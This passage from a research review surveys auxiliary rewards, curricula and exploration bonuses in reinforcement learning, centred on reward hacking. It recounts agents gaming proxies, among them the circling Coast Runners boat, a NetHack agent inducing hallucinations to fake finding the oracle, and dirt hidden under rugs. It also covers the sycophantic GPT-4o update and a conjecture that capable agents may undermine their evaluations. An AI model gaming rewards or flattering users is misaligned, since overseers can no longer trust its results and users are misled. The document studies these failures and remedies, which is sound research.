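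Most Atari games do not need much exploration, so a method could do well in this comparison just by switching the bonus off. The researchers therefore looked separately at the games in which the ordinary bonus had helped. In those games, EIPO averaged 436 and the ordinary bonus 385, on a scale relative to the agent without a bonus. The confidence intervals were very wide (roughly 109 to 875 for EIPO and 86 to 757 for the ordinary bonus), so these figures are evidence that EIPO kept the benefits of the bonus, but not that it added to them.

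Adjusting the weight during training seems to matter. EIPO had a 0.59 probability of beating a bonus that faded on a fixed schedule. In a handful of games, it also beat the best fixed weight found for each game. In most games α rose over time, reducing the bonus's relative weight, as one would expect if exploration becomes less useful. In *Carnival*, α fell late in training, just as the score jumped, and a bonus that only faded could not have made this change.

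EIPO's guarantee is weaker than the theorem for potentials. The method compares its exploring policy with the best task policy it has found, which may be far from optimal. If neither policy has ever earned task reward, both score zero, so the condition holds trivially and the agent can pursue the bonus freely. Like an agent with the ordinary bonus, it may or may not then find the task reward. EIPO's gains were also less consistent with a different curiosity bonus, although the researchers had not adjusted its settings for that bonus.

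### A separate policy for each reward

Another solution is to keep the rewards separate. In *Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias*, Yang, Meyer and de Nijs (2025) train one policy for the task reward and one for each auxiliary, or "assistance", reward. Every policy learns from all the experience. A controller picks which policy acts at each step, and it learns from the task reward alone. Assistance rewards can therefore affect what the agent experiences but not the reward used to train the controller. The researchers prove that with a suitable algorithm, such as table-based Q-learning, the method converges to the optimal policy whatever the assistance rewards are.

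The researchers tested the method, MATE, on a small battle in the computer game *StarCraft*, with three marines on the agents' side. The task reward was 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, which was too sparse to learn from. The assistance reward was for damage to the enemy and did not account for the marines' own survival. Agents trained on it won only about half their battles, with or without the task reward added, while agents trained with MATE won nearly all of theirs.

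IRAT, an earlier method that also keeps separate policies for the two rewards but limits how much they can differ, did about as well as MATE. The test therefore supports separating the rewards more than it supports MATE's design. The test also covered only one small map and one assistance reward, which led to reasonable play by itself. If an assistance reward led agents away from every win, the controller would have no successes to learn from and no basis for choosing another policy. Keeping the rewards separate also requires training more networks, since each marine needs three policies with one assistance reward, including the controller, and another policy for each further reward.

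## The view that help should come from outside the reward

A method like MATE controls the effects of an added reward, but the designer still has to choose that reward. Some researchers prefer to leave the reward unchanged and instead give the agent's network extra prediction tasks, change where episodes start, or add data, such as the human demonstrations used in R2D3. In their view, an agent with a sparse reward lacks information, and a second reward is a risky way to supply it.

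### Extra tasks for the network

*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) describes UNREAL, a DeepMind agent trained with auxiliary losses. UNREAL builds on A3C, an algorithm that learns from the task reward alone, and adds three tasks for the network to learn alongside the main one.

One task is reward prediction, in which the network gets three consecutive frames and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Since rewards are rare, it could nearly always be right by predicting zero, so the researchers took half of the training examples from moments just before a reward. Training the agent's estimates of its return on the same skewed sample would distort them, but the skew does no harm here because the agent never uses the reward predictions to choose actions.

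Pixel control has its own reward, which is how much the pixels change. The researchers divided the centre of the image into a grid of 400 cells, and for each cell the network learns which actions would change the pixels most. The agent never acts on what it learns this way, so pixel control works as an auxiliary loss. If the researchers had added pixel changes to the task reward instead, the agent could probably have earned plenty of reward by spinning on the spot.

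A third task retrains the agent's value estimates on recent experience. The researchers tested the agent on 13 levels of Labyrinth, a first-person game with mazes, fruit to collect and laser tag. With all three tasks, UNREAL averaged 87% of an expert human's score, compared with 54% for A3C. It needed about a tenth of the experience to match A3C's best scores. These figures come from the best three runs of each agent in a search over settings.

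Not every extra task helped. On three maze levels, Jaderberg and colleagues also trained the network to reproduce the image it had just received. The agent learned faster at first but ended with lower scores than plain A3C. They suspect that the training put too much weight on reproducing irrelevant parts of the image, because rewarding objects were rarely in view.

A3C made progress on all but one of the Labyrinth levels, so most of the rewards were within reach without help. This was not true of Hard-Eight, where the agent failed even with pixel control. An agent can learn to recognise a key without learning to fetch it. Reward prediction helps even less before the first success, because the correct prediction until then is always zero.

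### Language agents that predict what happens next

*ENVRL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies auxiliary losses to language models that act over many turns. The two test environments are ALFWorld, where the model does household chores by typing commands, and WebShop, where it searches an online shop for a product that matches an instruction. The reward depends on the final result.

The method, EnvRL, adds two losses. For state prediction, the model predicts the text it will see after an action. For inverse dynamics, it gets two successive observations and works out which action came between them. The combined loss at training step t is

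L(t) = L_RL + λ(t) · (L_SP + L_ID), with λ(t) = λ₀ · ½(1 + cos(πt/T))

where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, L_SP and L_ID are the two prediction losses, and T is the total number of steps. The weight λ falls smoothly from λ₀ to zero. Both losses use attempts that the model has already made, so they add little computation.

The researchers tested variations on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The basic algorithm was GRPO, which makes several attempts at each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. These are the success rates, in percent:

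| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 72.8 | 56.8 |
| With EnvRL (λ₀ = 0.2) | 77.4 | 67.0 |
| Weight stays at 0.2 throughout | 74.2 | 62.8 |
| Weight starts at 0.4 and decays | 72.3 | 57.8 |
| State prediction only | 73.5 | 64.5 |
| Inverse dynamics only | 71.9 | 66.0 |

When the weight did not decay, EnvRL lost more than two thirds of its gain on ALFWorld and about two fifths on WebShop. Doubling the starting weight removed almost all of the benefit. The WebShop gain is much larger than the variation between the three training runs, but the ALFWorld gain is less certain. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains over GRPO were only 2.8 and 2.5 points.

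Every row of the table had the same reward and the same best possible policy, but the extra losses changed which policy the model had when training stopped. A designer who uses these losses avoids adding a new loophole to the reward but has another weight to tune.

### Starting near the goal

Another way to get a first success is to start the agent near the goal and gradually move the start back, as in the Rubik's cube experiment. In the key-and-door example, the door is still the only thing that gives a reward, but the agent needs about two episodes to find each choice, or about 40 in total instead of a million. This estimate ignores the time needed to learn from each success.

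The method is called a reverse curriculum. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), a survey, traces it to an early method called learning from easy missions. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, by Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), introduced a way to choose the starting points automatically. Their method begins with a single state where the task is complete. It takes short bursts of random actions from there and uses the states it reaches as starting points. After some training, it keeps the starting points from which the agent succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time, and takes new bursts from those. It also mixes in old starting points so that the agent does not forget how to complete the task from them.

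They tested this on a simulated arm with seven joints. In one task the arm had to fit a ring over a peg and slide it down, and in the other it had to insert a key into a lock and turn it. When episodes started from positions across the whole range, an established algorithm reached the goal about 10% of the time with the ring and 2% with the key, almost always from starts very close to the goal. With the reverse curriculum, the same algorithm also learned to succeed from many distant starts.

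The paper also compares help from outside the reward with changes to the reward itself. A reward for bringing the ring closer to the bottom of the peg teaches the arm to put the ring down beside the peg. Florensa and colleagues also tried adding a distance penalty to their curriculum. It made little difference on the ring task and made performance on the key task considerably worse. They tested only this simple penalty, so the result doesn't rule out that a better auxiliary reward could help.

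The method needs a way to start an episode in any state, one known goal state, and an environment in which random actions can lead from the goal to the starting points and back. Catacora Ocana and colleagues give the example of a goal at the bottom of a cliff that the agent cannot climb. Random actions from the goal never reach the top, so the curriculum never includes the real start. The method also fails in the plain key-and-door example, because no choice leads backwards. The figure of 40 episodes assumes that a designer can list the earlier states and place the agent in them.

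Even when all three conditions hold, the starting points may be unrepresentative. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation*, warn that the agent may then overfit to them, or that the curriculum may spread outwards too slowly. To address this, they train several agents in parallel and regularly swap the agents' value estimators.

### Returning before exploring

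A designer who does not know a goal state can work forwards instead. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) attribute most failures of exploration to two problems. In detachment, the agent forgets how to get back to a promising place it once reached. In derailment, it tries to go back, but its random exploratory actions throw it off the route.

The Go-Explore method keeps an archive of places the agent has reached and the actions that led there. It picks a place from the archive, returns to it without exploring on the way, and then explores from there, usually with random actions. It adds any new places to the archive and repeats. To keep the archive small, it groups similar states into cells. On Atari games, it does this by shrinking each screen image to a coarse grey version, so that similar screens look the same.

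In the plain key-and-door example, an agent that always returned to the furthest point it had reached would make 20 wrong choices on average before its twentieth correct one. So it would open the door in about 21 episodes, even if it forgot which options had failed.

When Go-Explore returns by restoring a saved state of the simulator, it produces a list of actions that may fail if anything changes. A second phase therefore trains a policy on the best lists while adding randomness to the game. This phase uses a form of reverse curriculum, which starts the agent near the end of a list and moves the starting point back toward the beginning. On *Montezuma's Revenge* the final policies averaged 43,791 points, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method tested under the same conditions. On *Pitfall*, where earlier methods had scored nothing, they averaged 6,954, slightly more than an average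 human player.

The researchers then replaced the coarse images with cells based on the agent's room and position and, in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the level and the keys it held. Go-Explore's average score on that game rose to about 1.7 million, above the human record of 1.2 million. Much of this success therefore depended on people choosing the right information to define the cells.

A robot experiment by Ecoffet and colleagues tests whether such knowledge works better outside the reward. A simulated arm had to put an object on a particular shelf, and two of the four shelves had latched doors. One agent got a bonus for reaching cells it had rarely visited, but it never learned to grasp reliably and found no task reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore used the same cells to decide where to return to, and it found ways to put the object on every shelf with a fiftieth of the experience. Policies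 trained on those solutions succeeded in 99% of trials.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because only Go-Explore could restore the simulator. Restoring states is not enough by itself, though. *Go-Explore* (2019), an earlier paper on the method, reports that classical planning algorithms score zero on *Montezuma's Revenge* because there are too many states to search. Restoring states is not essential either, since in another version the agent learned a policy for returning to cells instead. With cells based on rooms and keys, this version averaged 97,728 points, far fewer than the version that restored states but well above earlier methods and the average human.

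### What a curriculum can still change

None of these methods changes how the reward ranks policies. Florensa and colleagues point out that a policy optimal for one set of starting points is also optimal for another, as long as both cover the same states. This may not hold for an agent that stops short of the optimum. In one of their mazes, some agents trained from starting points throughout learned to reach the goal from only one side, probably because their first few successes all came from that side.

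A badly chosen curriculum can also leave an agent worse off than no curriculum. Mirsky, Shperberg and colleagues (2022), in *Task Factorization in Curriculum Learning*, call this negative transfer and note that a practice task's difficulty is hard to predict. For example, a maze may become easier when walls are removed, because this opens a direct route, or when walls are added, because this leaves fewer wrong turns.

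Any fault in the task reward also remains. Some of the action lists that Go-Explore found for the robot arm put the object down gently on the shelf, and others threw it. The reward depends only on where the object ends up, so it does not favour gentle placement, though the designer presumably would if the object were a cup. Training only on the gentle lists might produce a gentle policy, but the designer would then be relying on the choice of data to express a preference that the reward leaves out.

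Designers can also build their preferences into the search. The version of Go-Explore with cells based on rooms and keys gave extra weight to states with more keys when choosing where to return. This resembles an auxiliary reward for keys, but the final policy is not trained to maximise it. A mistake in this weight would waste exploration or miss a good route, but it would not reward the policy for collecting keys for their own sake.

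### Gates and tests as proxies

A curriculum needs a rule for when to move on to the next stage, and that rule can be wrong too. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, argues that these rules, which the paper calls gates, are proxies, as are rewards, evaluation scripts and the example motions an agent imitates. The evidence comes from training a simulated humanoid robot in four stages.

In one exercise, the robot had to stand on one leg and lift the other by following a reference motion. The gate enlarged the motion whenever the error, averaged over ten joints and the whole exercise, was below 0.25 radians. The hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 59 degrees, or about 1.03 radians, but the logged average was only 0.06 to 0.07. A miss that large in one joint, for about 30% of the exercise, adds only 0.03 to the average. If the other nine joints were perfect, the hip could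 miss by 8.3 radians, more than a full turn, during that time before the gate stopped enlarging the motion.

The gate approved all seven increases as soon as its time limit allowed. Also requiring the robot not to fall did not help, since a robot that keeps both feet on the ground doesn't fall. Bora recommends checking the largest error instead of the average, checking that the foot has left the ground, and treating a gate that never blocks an increase as untested.

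The evaluation scripts also had faults. In one test, 88% of the robots fell after a sideways push of 0.5 metres per second, but only 50% fell after a push of 2.0 metres per second from the same side. The script had started all the robots together and pushed them after the same delay, so each push hit every robot at the same point in its stride. Testing more robots would have made the figures more precise without correcting this error. When the script pushed each robot at a random moment, the share of walking robots that fell rose steadily with the strength of the push, from 3% to 47%.

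Another measure, foot height, was 61% to 69% of the target during training. Without the random variation that training adds to its actions, the robot did not lift its foot at all. The variation had been tipping the foot onto its toe, which the script counted as height.

These results come from a single training run of one simulated robot, so they show that such errors happen but not how often. Bora also claims that training optimises against a gate just as it does against a reward, which seems too strong for this case. The robot earned nothing for passing, and a gate that approves everything cannot favour one policy over another. The gate failed to catch a bad policy, but it did not push the robot towards one, as a bad reward would have. Reverse curricula are less prone to this error because their gate is the success rate on the task itself, which shares any faults in the task reward but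 adds no second measure of progress.

The same project also produced evidence for looking outside the reward. In the original reference motion for the leg lift, the robot's centre of mass was 21 centimetres to the side of the supporting foot, so no policy could have followed it without falling. Seven changes to the rewards, starting positions and exploration failed to get the robot onto one leg. After Bora corrected the motion by leaning the supporting leg, the robot kept its other foot off the ground for the whole exercise by playing the motion back with no learned corrections.

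## The view that every added reward can be exploited

Many researchers look for help outside the reward because they expect agents to exploit whatever designers put into it. They often cite the boat in *Coast Runners*, which circled for targets instead of finishing the race. According to the original account, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the reward was the game's own score, which came from hitting targets, not directly from progress along the course. OpenAI had assumed that this score would reflect success in the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets and timed each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

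Like the circling bicycle, the boat agent was repeatedly rewarded for something that usually accompanies success, without ever succeeding. It is not strictly a case of an auxiliary reward going wrong, though, because the researchers had not added the targets to a reward that already worked. The game's makers presumably placed the targets for people who already wanted to win the race.

On the pessimistic view, any added reward that changes how policies rank will favour some worse behaviour over a better one, however carefully it is designed, and a designer should expect a capable agent to find that behaviour.

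### Three policies and two rewards

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Joar Skalse and colleagues, turns this view into a mathematical question. Take two rewards that give a policy π the expected returns J₁(π) and J₂(π). They are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Otherwise they are unhackable. A tie under either reward does not count as a disagreement. Suppose an agent can choose among three policies:

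| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 9 |

Policy A scores higher than B under both rewards, but C is the worst policy under the true reward and the best under the proxy, so the pair of rewards is hackable. Suppose an agent starts with B and repeatedly switches to the policy with the next-highest proxy return. Its true return rises from 8 to 10 when it moves to A, then falls to 2 when it moves to C. A designer who checked only the first switch would conclude that the proxy worked.

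If the agent could not carry out C, the same two rewards would be unhackable. Hackability therefore depends on both the rewards and what the agent can do.

### Why nearly every proxy is hackable

Suppose the designer lowers C's proxy return to 4. The proxy returns are now 6, 5 and 4, in the same order as the true returns. But an agent may choose between policies at random. If it follows A in 60% of episodes and C in the rest, its proxy return is 5.2, above B's 5, but its true return is 6.8, below B's 8.

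To prevent this, the designer has to raise B's proxy return to 5.5. B's true return lies three quarters of the way from C's to A's, and its proxy return must lie at the same point between their proxy returns. Every proxy return is then a quarter of the true return plus 3.5, so the proxy is the true reward on another scale.

Skalse and colleagues prove a more general result. It applies to any environment with finitely many states, all reachable, and a finite number of actions (at least two). Each reward must depend only on the current state and action. If two such rewards are unhackable on the set of all stochastic policies, which can choose actions with any probabilities, then either they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. The theorem covers policies that depend only on the current state, which cannot pick A or C at the start of an episode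 and stick to it. The proof is harder for these policies, but the conclusion is the same.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the theorem from a more general one by considering all the small changes to a policy that gives every action some probability. If one of these changes raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, the pair of rewards is hackable. No such change exists if both returns rise fastest in the same direction, but if that holds everywhere, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

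The result also holds for any smaller set of policies that includes all the slight variations on some policy. It still holds if we consider only policies that come close to the best proxy return, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

A finite set of policies makes it easier to find a proxy reward that can't be exploited. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, a robot should clean three equally important rooms, and the proxy rewards it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen. If the robot can only clean a room or leave it, this proxy never gives a higher reward for a worse result. A proxy that rewards only the attic can, because it gives more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms.

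If the robot can choose the probability of cleaning each room, even the proxy that rewards two rooms is hackable. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the attic and the kitchen, each with probability 0.9, earns 0.9 under the proxy and 1.8 under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition that excludes sets so simple that every non-constant reward ranks their policies in one order or its reverse.

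The theorem does not apply to potential-based shaping because such shaping preserves the ranking of policies. If the task reward matches the true objective, almost any addition that changes this ranking makes the combined reward hackable, however small its weight.

### What "hackable" does not establish

The flat bonus of 0.1 for picking up the key in the plain key-and-door example is hackable too, even though opening the door remains the best policy. Suppose one policy always gets the key and then always makes a wrong choice. Ignoring discounting, it earns 0.1 per episode and never opens the door. Another policy gets the first choice right one time in a hundred and every later choice right, so it opens the door in 1% of episodes but earns an average of only 0.011 per episode. The policy that never succeeds therefore earns more combined reward. An agent that keeps improving will still end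 up opening the door, which earns 1.1.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition does not account for how likely training is to reach a policy, or how much true return is at stake. A proxy can also count as hackable because it undervalues excellent behaviour that training is very unlikely to produce, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change.

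*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" and offers another. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the agent's behaviour before training. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states it, the proxy is hackable if

J_true(π*_proxy) < J_true(π_ref)

where π*_proxy is the best policy under the proxy and π_ref is the reference policy. If B is the reference in the three-policy example and the proxy meets the correlation condition, C counts as hacking because its true return is 2 rather than 8. A proxy that merely swapped two policies with true returns of 8 and 7.99 would be hackable under the older definition, but would pass this test if the reference policy did worse than both.

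A policy that does worse than a reference policy may still be better than no agent at all. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) therefore use the value of deploying no agent as the threshold for harm. They measure how far an outcome falls from that threshold towards the value of a world arranged without regard to what people want. If deploying no agent were worth 1, policy C would still be better than no agent.

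Training can also increase hacking without meeting the strict definition. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) divides a language model's answers into correct ones, wrong ones that the checker accepts, and ones it rejects. The reward depends only on the share accepted. If correct answers rise from 50% to 60% and accepted wrong ones from 5% to 15%, hacking has tripled but the model has improved. If correct answers instead fall to 45% while accepted wrong ones still rise to 15%, the reward rises from 55% to 60% even though the true return has fallen.

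*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) goes further than the theorem and claims that some hacking is a stable outcome under any finite evaluation. It advises designers to widen their evaluation whenever they give an agent new tools, and to concentrate on high-risk behaviour instead of trying to eliminate hacking. It also conjectures that sufficiently capable agents may undermine the evaluation itself.

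### Rewarding a means as an end

Small additions to the reward can do great harm in some environments. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this in an environment with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state. From there it can reach an intermediate state, which gives a reward of −1, and then the goal, which gives a large reward and sends it back to the common state. It can also stay in the intermediate state and receive −1 at every step.

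Suppose leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average and the goal gives a reward of 100. An agent that keeps going to the goal earns 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer adds a reward of 5 for the intermediate state because it leads to the goal. Under this proxy, going to the goal earns 105 every 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. The best policy under the proxy is therefore to stay there forever, where the true return is −1 per step, the worst possible. Any reward above about 0.99 for the intermediate state, less than a hundredth of the goal's reward, has the same effect.

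Marklund and colleagues attribute the failure to the environment, which prevents the agent from visiting the goal often but lets it remain in a state that is useful for reaching the goal yet bad in itself. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, though they expect similar failures in more complex environments. The agent that repeatedly picked up the key could similarly keep repeating a step toward the goal.

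People can introduce this mistake without writing the reward themselves. Someone who dislikes vegetables may choose them for health reasons, and a system that learns rewards from choices may infer that the person enjoys them. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people judge short sequences partly by what will follow, a standard learning method can learn a state's value in place of its reward. In the three-state example, this also leads to the worst possible policy.

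### Hallucinating the oracle

In other cases, the fault lies in the task reward and an added reward helps the agent reach it. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, trained agents to play *NetHack*, a dungeon game that generates new levels for every episode. The game displays short messages, such as "The door opens." A language model, Llama 2, compared pairs of these messages and chose the better one, and the researchers trained a reward function r_φ on its choices. The added reward for a message m was

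r_aux(m) = r_φ(m) / N(m)^β if r_φ(m) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

where N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode, so repeating an event pays less and less. On its own, this reward led to sensible play. The agents killed more monsters and survived longer than agents trained on the game's score, and even scored higher.

In the hardest task, finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down, earned the agent a reward of 50. Nobody had reported meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. An agent trained on both rewards succeeded about 30% of the time, yet it almost never left the first level.

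The agent learned to survive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mould. It then killed the mould and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations, and approached another monster without attacking it. If the agent survived and was still hallucinating, the monster sometimes looked like the oracle, and the environment recorded a success.

An agent trained on the task reward alone did not learn this trick. Klissarov and colleagues call the phenomenon misalignment by composition, meaning that two rewards produce acceptable behaviour separately but not together. The task-only agent's acceptable behaviour is weaker evidence than it seems, because that agent made no useful progress and so had little chance to exploit the flaw. With the added reward, an agent gained the survival skills it needed to do so.

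A designer who inspected only the added reward would probably not have predicted this. When the researchers reworded the language model's instructions but kept nearly the same meaning, the agent learned to go down and find the real oracle. They also tried changing the task reward to count a success only when the agent was not hallucinating. Agents succeeded less often but still did well, so the designer could correct the task reward and keep the added one.

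Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) later matched Motif's performance with a reward that the system learns while the agent plays (*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*). This kind of reward is even harder to check in advance because it does not exist until training is under way.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

An added reward can also upset the balance among existing ones. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

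According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also included changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been restraining sycophancy.

A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer's combined score is 0.90 and the flattering answer's is 0.74. With equal weights, the combined scores are 0.75 and 0.80, so training favours the flattering answer even though the underlying scores are the same.

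OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not report the effect of each change separately, so its account does not show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Automated evaluations and small user trials looked good, although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. None of the tests evaluated sycophancy specifically. The user trials generally relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, so they probably had the same fault as the reward they were supposed to check.

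### Reading the reward as evidence

One reply to the pessimistic view is that an agent need not take its reward literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. It builds on Singh and colleagues' optimal reward problem, but studies the limits of the designer rather than those of the agent.

They assume that a designer tends to choose a proxy that leads to good behaviour in the environment used for training. Suppose φ(ξ) lists the features of a route ξ, such as how much grass it crosses, and a reward is a weighted sum of these features. For true weights w_true and written weights w_proxy, the assumption is

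P(w_proxy | w_true) ∝ exp(β · 𝔼[w_true · φ(ξ)])

The average is over the routes a robot would take in the training environment if it followed w_proxy. A larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible set of true weights, given the weights the designer wrote.

In one test, a designer wanted a robot to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass. The training maps contained only dirt, grass and the target, so the designer did not think about lava. The test maps were 5% lava, and a robot that followed the written reward literally could drive through it. Under inverse reward design, the robot can infer that any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the written weight is not evidence of whether the designer wants it to avoid lava.

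The robot still has to act on its uncertainty. The researchers had it choose the route that did best under the least favourable weights from a sample, which led it round the lava. If it had maximised the average reward over all the possibilities, it would have acted as if that average were certain. The same method helped when two sensors had agreed about the target in training but disagreed in the test, because the robot went to the target that both sensors recognised.

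The method worked reliably when the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. It did worse when the robot relied on a classifier that had not been trained on lava and sometimes labeled it as the target. The cautious robot also avoids pleasant surprises, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it should ask the designer about unfamiliar things, but they did not test this.

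Inverse reward design would probably not have helped the boat in *Coast Runners*. The method assumes that the written reward works well in the training environment, but the boat learned to circle in a lagoon in that very environment. An agent using the method would take the circling as evidence of what the designer wanted.

### Limits instead of penalties

A designer can also restrict what the agent may do. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximises its expected reward J_R while keeping an expected cost J_C below a limit d:

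maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

An agent will still behave badly under a penalty if doing so earns enough reward to outweigh it, whereas a limit removes the policies that break it, however much reward they earn. Chen and colleagues' EIPO used a related idea by restricting exploration to policies that earned the maximum task reward. Skalse and colleagues list constrained reinforcement learning among the alternatives to simply maximising a reward. Their theorem still applies if the remaining policies include all the slight variations on one of them, so a limit may exclude the worst policies without making the proxy unhackable.

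*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests a remedy of this sort on a 5 × 5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The agent has 40 steps to vacuum up the dirt, one patch at a time, and take it to the bin. It can also cover dirt with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a sensor that counts clean-looking cells, up to 24. The true reward counts deliveries to the bin.

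Before training any agents, Osei compared two hand-written policies on 20 layouts. The policy that covered dirt averaged a sensor reading of 24.0 with no deliveries. The policy that delivered dirt averaged a reading of 23.9 with 3.6 deliveries, so the sensor reading barely distinguished the two.

Osei then trained one agent on the proxy with potential-based shaping, and another with a penalty of 2 each time it covered dirt or ended an episode still carrying some. Their final policies gave these results on a single layout:

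| | Proxy only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes | 500 | 800 |
| Final sensor reading | 23 | 23 |
| Deliveries, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Patches covered | 2 | 0 |

The penalty may have helped, but the second agent also trained for longer and learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch. The comparison cannot separate these effects. Osei writes that the second agent's policy was free of abandoned dirt, but its recorded cost of 1, with nothing covered, means it finished while still carrying a patch. The first agent's results are also inconsistent, since its final reading of 23 implies that three patches had disappeared from view, whereas the tally of its proxy reward gives two.

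Despite its name, the method uses a fixed penalty and not a limit. Osei proves that a real limit would give a guarantee. Each patch that disappears from view has been delivered, covered or left in the agent's possession at the end, so over an episode

proxy total = true total + cost total

If the agent can incur a penalty at most K times, its total true reward is at least its total proxy reward minus K. Osei did not train an agent with such a limit.

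This case is unusually easy because subtracting the cost once from the proxy gives exactly the true total. A designer who can measure the cost can therefore already calculate the true reward. Measuring the cost required knowing both ways of cheating and being able to detect them. OpenAI had no comparable measure of sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update.

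## Whether exploration bonuses survive combined difficulties

An exploration bonus requires far less knowledge of the task than a penalty like Osei's, because it rewards novelty, which the agent can measure for itself. A designer could in principle add the same bonus to any task with a sparse reward. But every bonus relies on a measure of novelty, which can fail when the environment is also partly hidden from the agent, behaves randomly or changes between episodes.

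### Three measures of novelty

The simplest bonus counts visits:

r_aux = 1/√N(s′)

where N(s′) is the number of times the agent has been in the state it has just reached. The first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. An agent that learns from images may rarely see exactly the same one twice, so researchers either count groups of similar images or use a statistical model to estimate how often something like the current image has appeared.

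The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), from 2017, rewards surprise instead:

r_aux = ‖f(φ(s), a) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ(s) is a list of features that a neural network extracts from the state s. A second network, f, predicts the next state's features, φ(s′), from φ(s) and the action a, and the bonus is the squared error of its prediction. To learn which features matter, ICM trains another network to infer from φ(s) and φ(s′) which action the agent took. Only things the agent can affect help with this, so the features should leave out, for example, leaves moving in the wind.

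Random network distillation (RND), the 2018 bonus that Chen and colleagues used in their Atari tests, does not predict the future at all:

r_aux = ‖g(s′) − h(s′)‖²

Here h is the fixed, random network, and g learns to copy its output, most accurately on states the agent has visited often.

All of these bonuses fade over the course of training but hardly change within a single episode.

### Early successes

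*Montezuma's Revenge*, on which DQN had never scored, became the best-known test. DQN-CTS, a 2016 agent that added estimated visit counts to DQN, found around 15 rooms per run. According to Catacora Ocana and colleagues, RND was the first method trained directly on the game to reach about 11,000 points, a couple of years before general-purpose methods did.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested bonuses based on prediction error in a three-dimensional maze with nine rooms. The only task reward was 1 for reaching the goal, which was in the room furthest from the start. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal, while agents with a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

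Burda and colleagues also trained agents on curiosity alone in 48 Atari games, with no score and no signal that an episode had ended. Agents with features like ICM's collected more points than random play in 75% of the games. They suggest that this is because game designers use new sights to lead players forward. In *Breakout*, for example, knocking out bricks scores points and leaves a more complicated pattern for the agent to predict. Games may therefore be an unusually favourable test of curiosity. Even so, curious agents did worse than random ones in some games.

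### The way back from the key

The first locked door in *Montezuma's Revenge* is near the starting point, so the player normally has to walk back with the key. In the standard game, DQN-CTS learned to skip the walk back by picking up the key and then killing its own character, which reappeared at the start still holding the key. Roderick, Grimm and Tellex (2018) removed this shortcut by giving the player one life per episode instead of six, and the same agent could no longer leave the first room.

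Their explanation, as Catacora Ocana and colleagues describe it, is that the agent's counts did not distinguish a place seen with the key from the same place seen without it. The key is so small on the screen that the two images look almost identical, which made the way back look as familiar to the agent as the way out.

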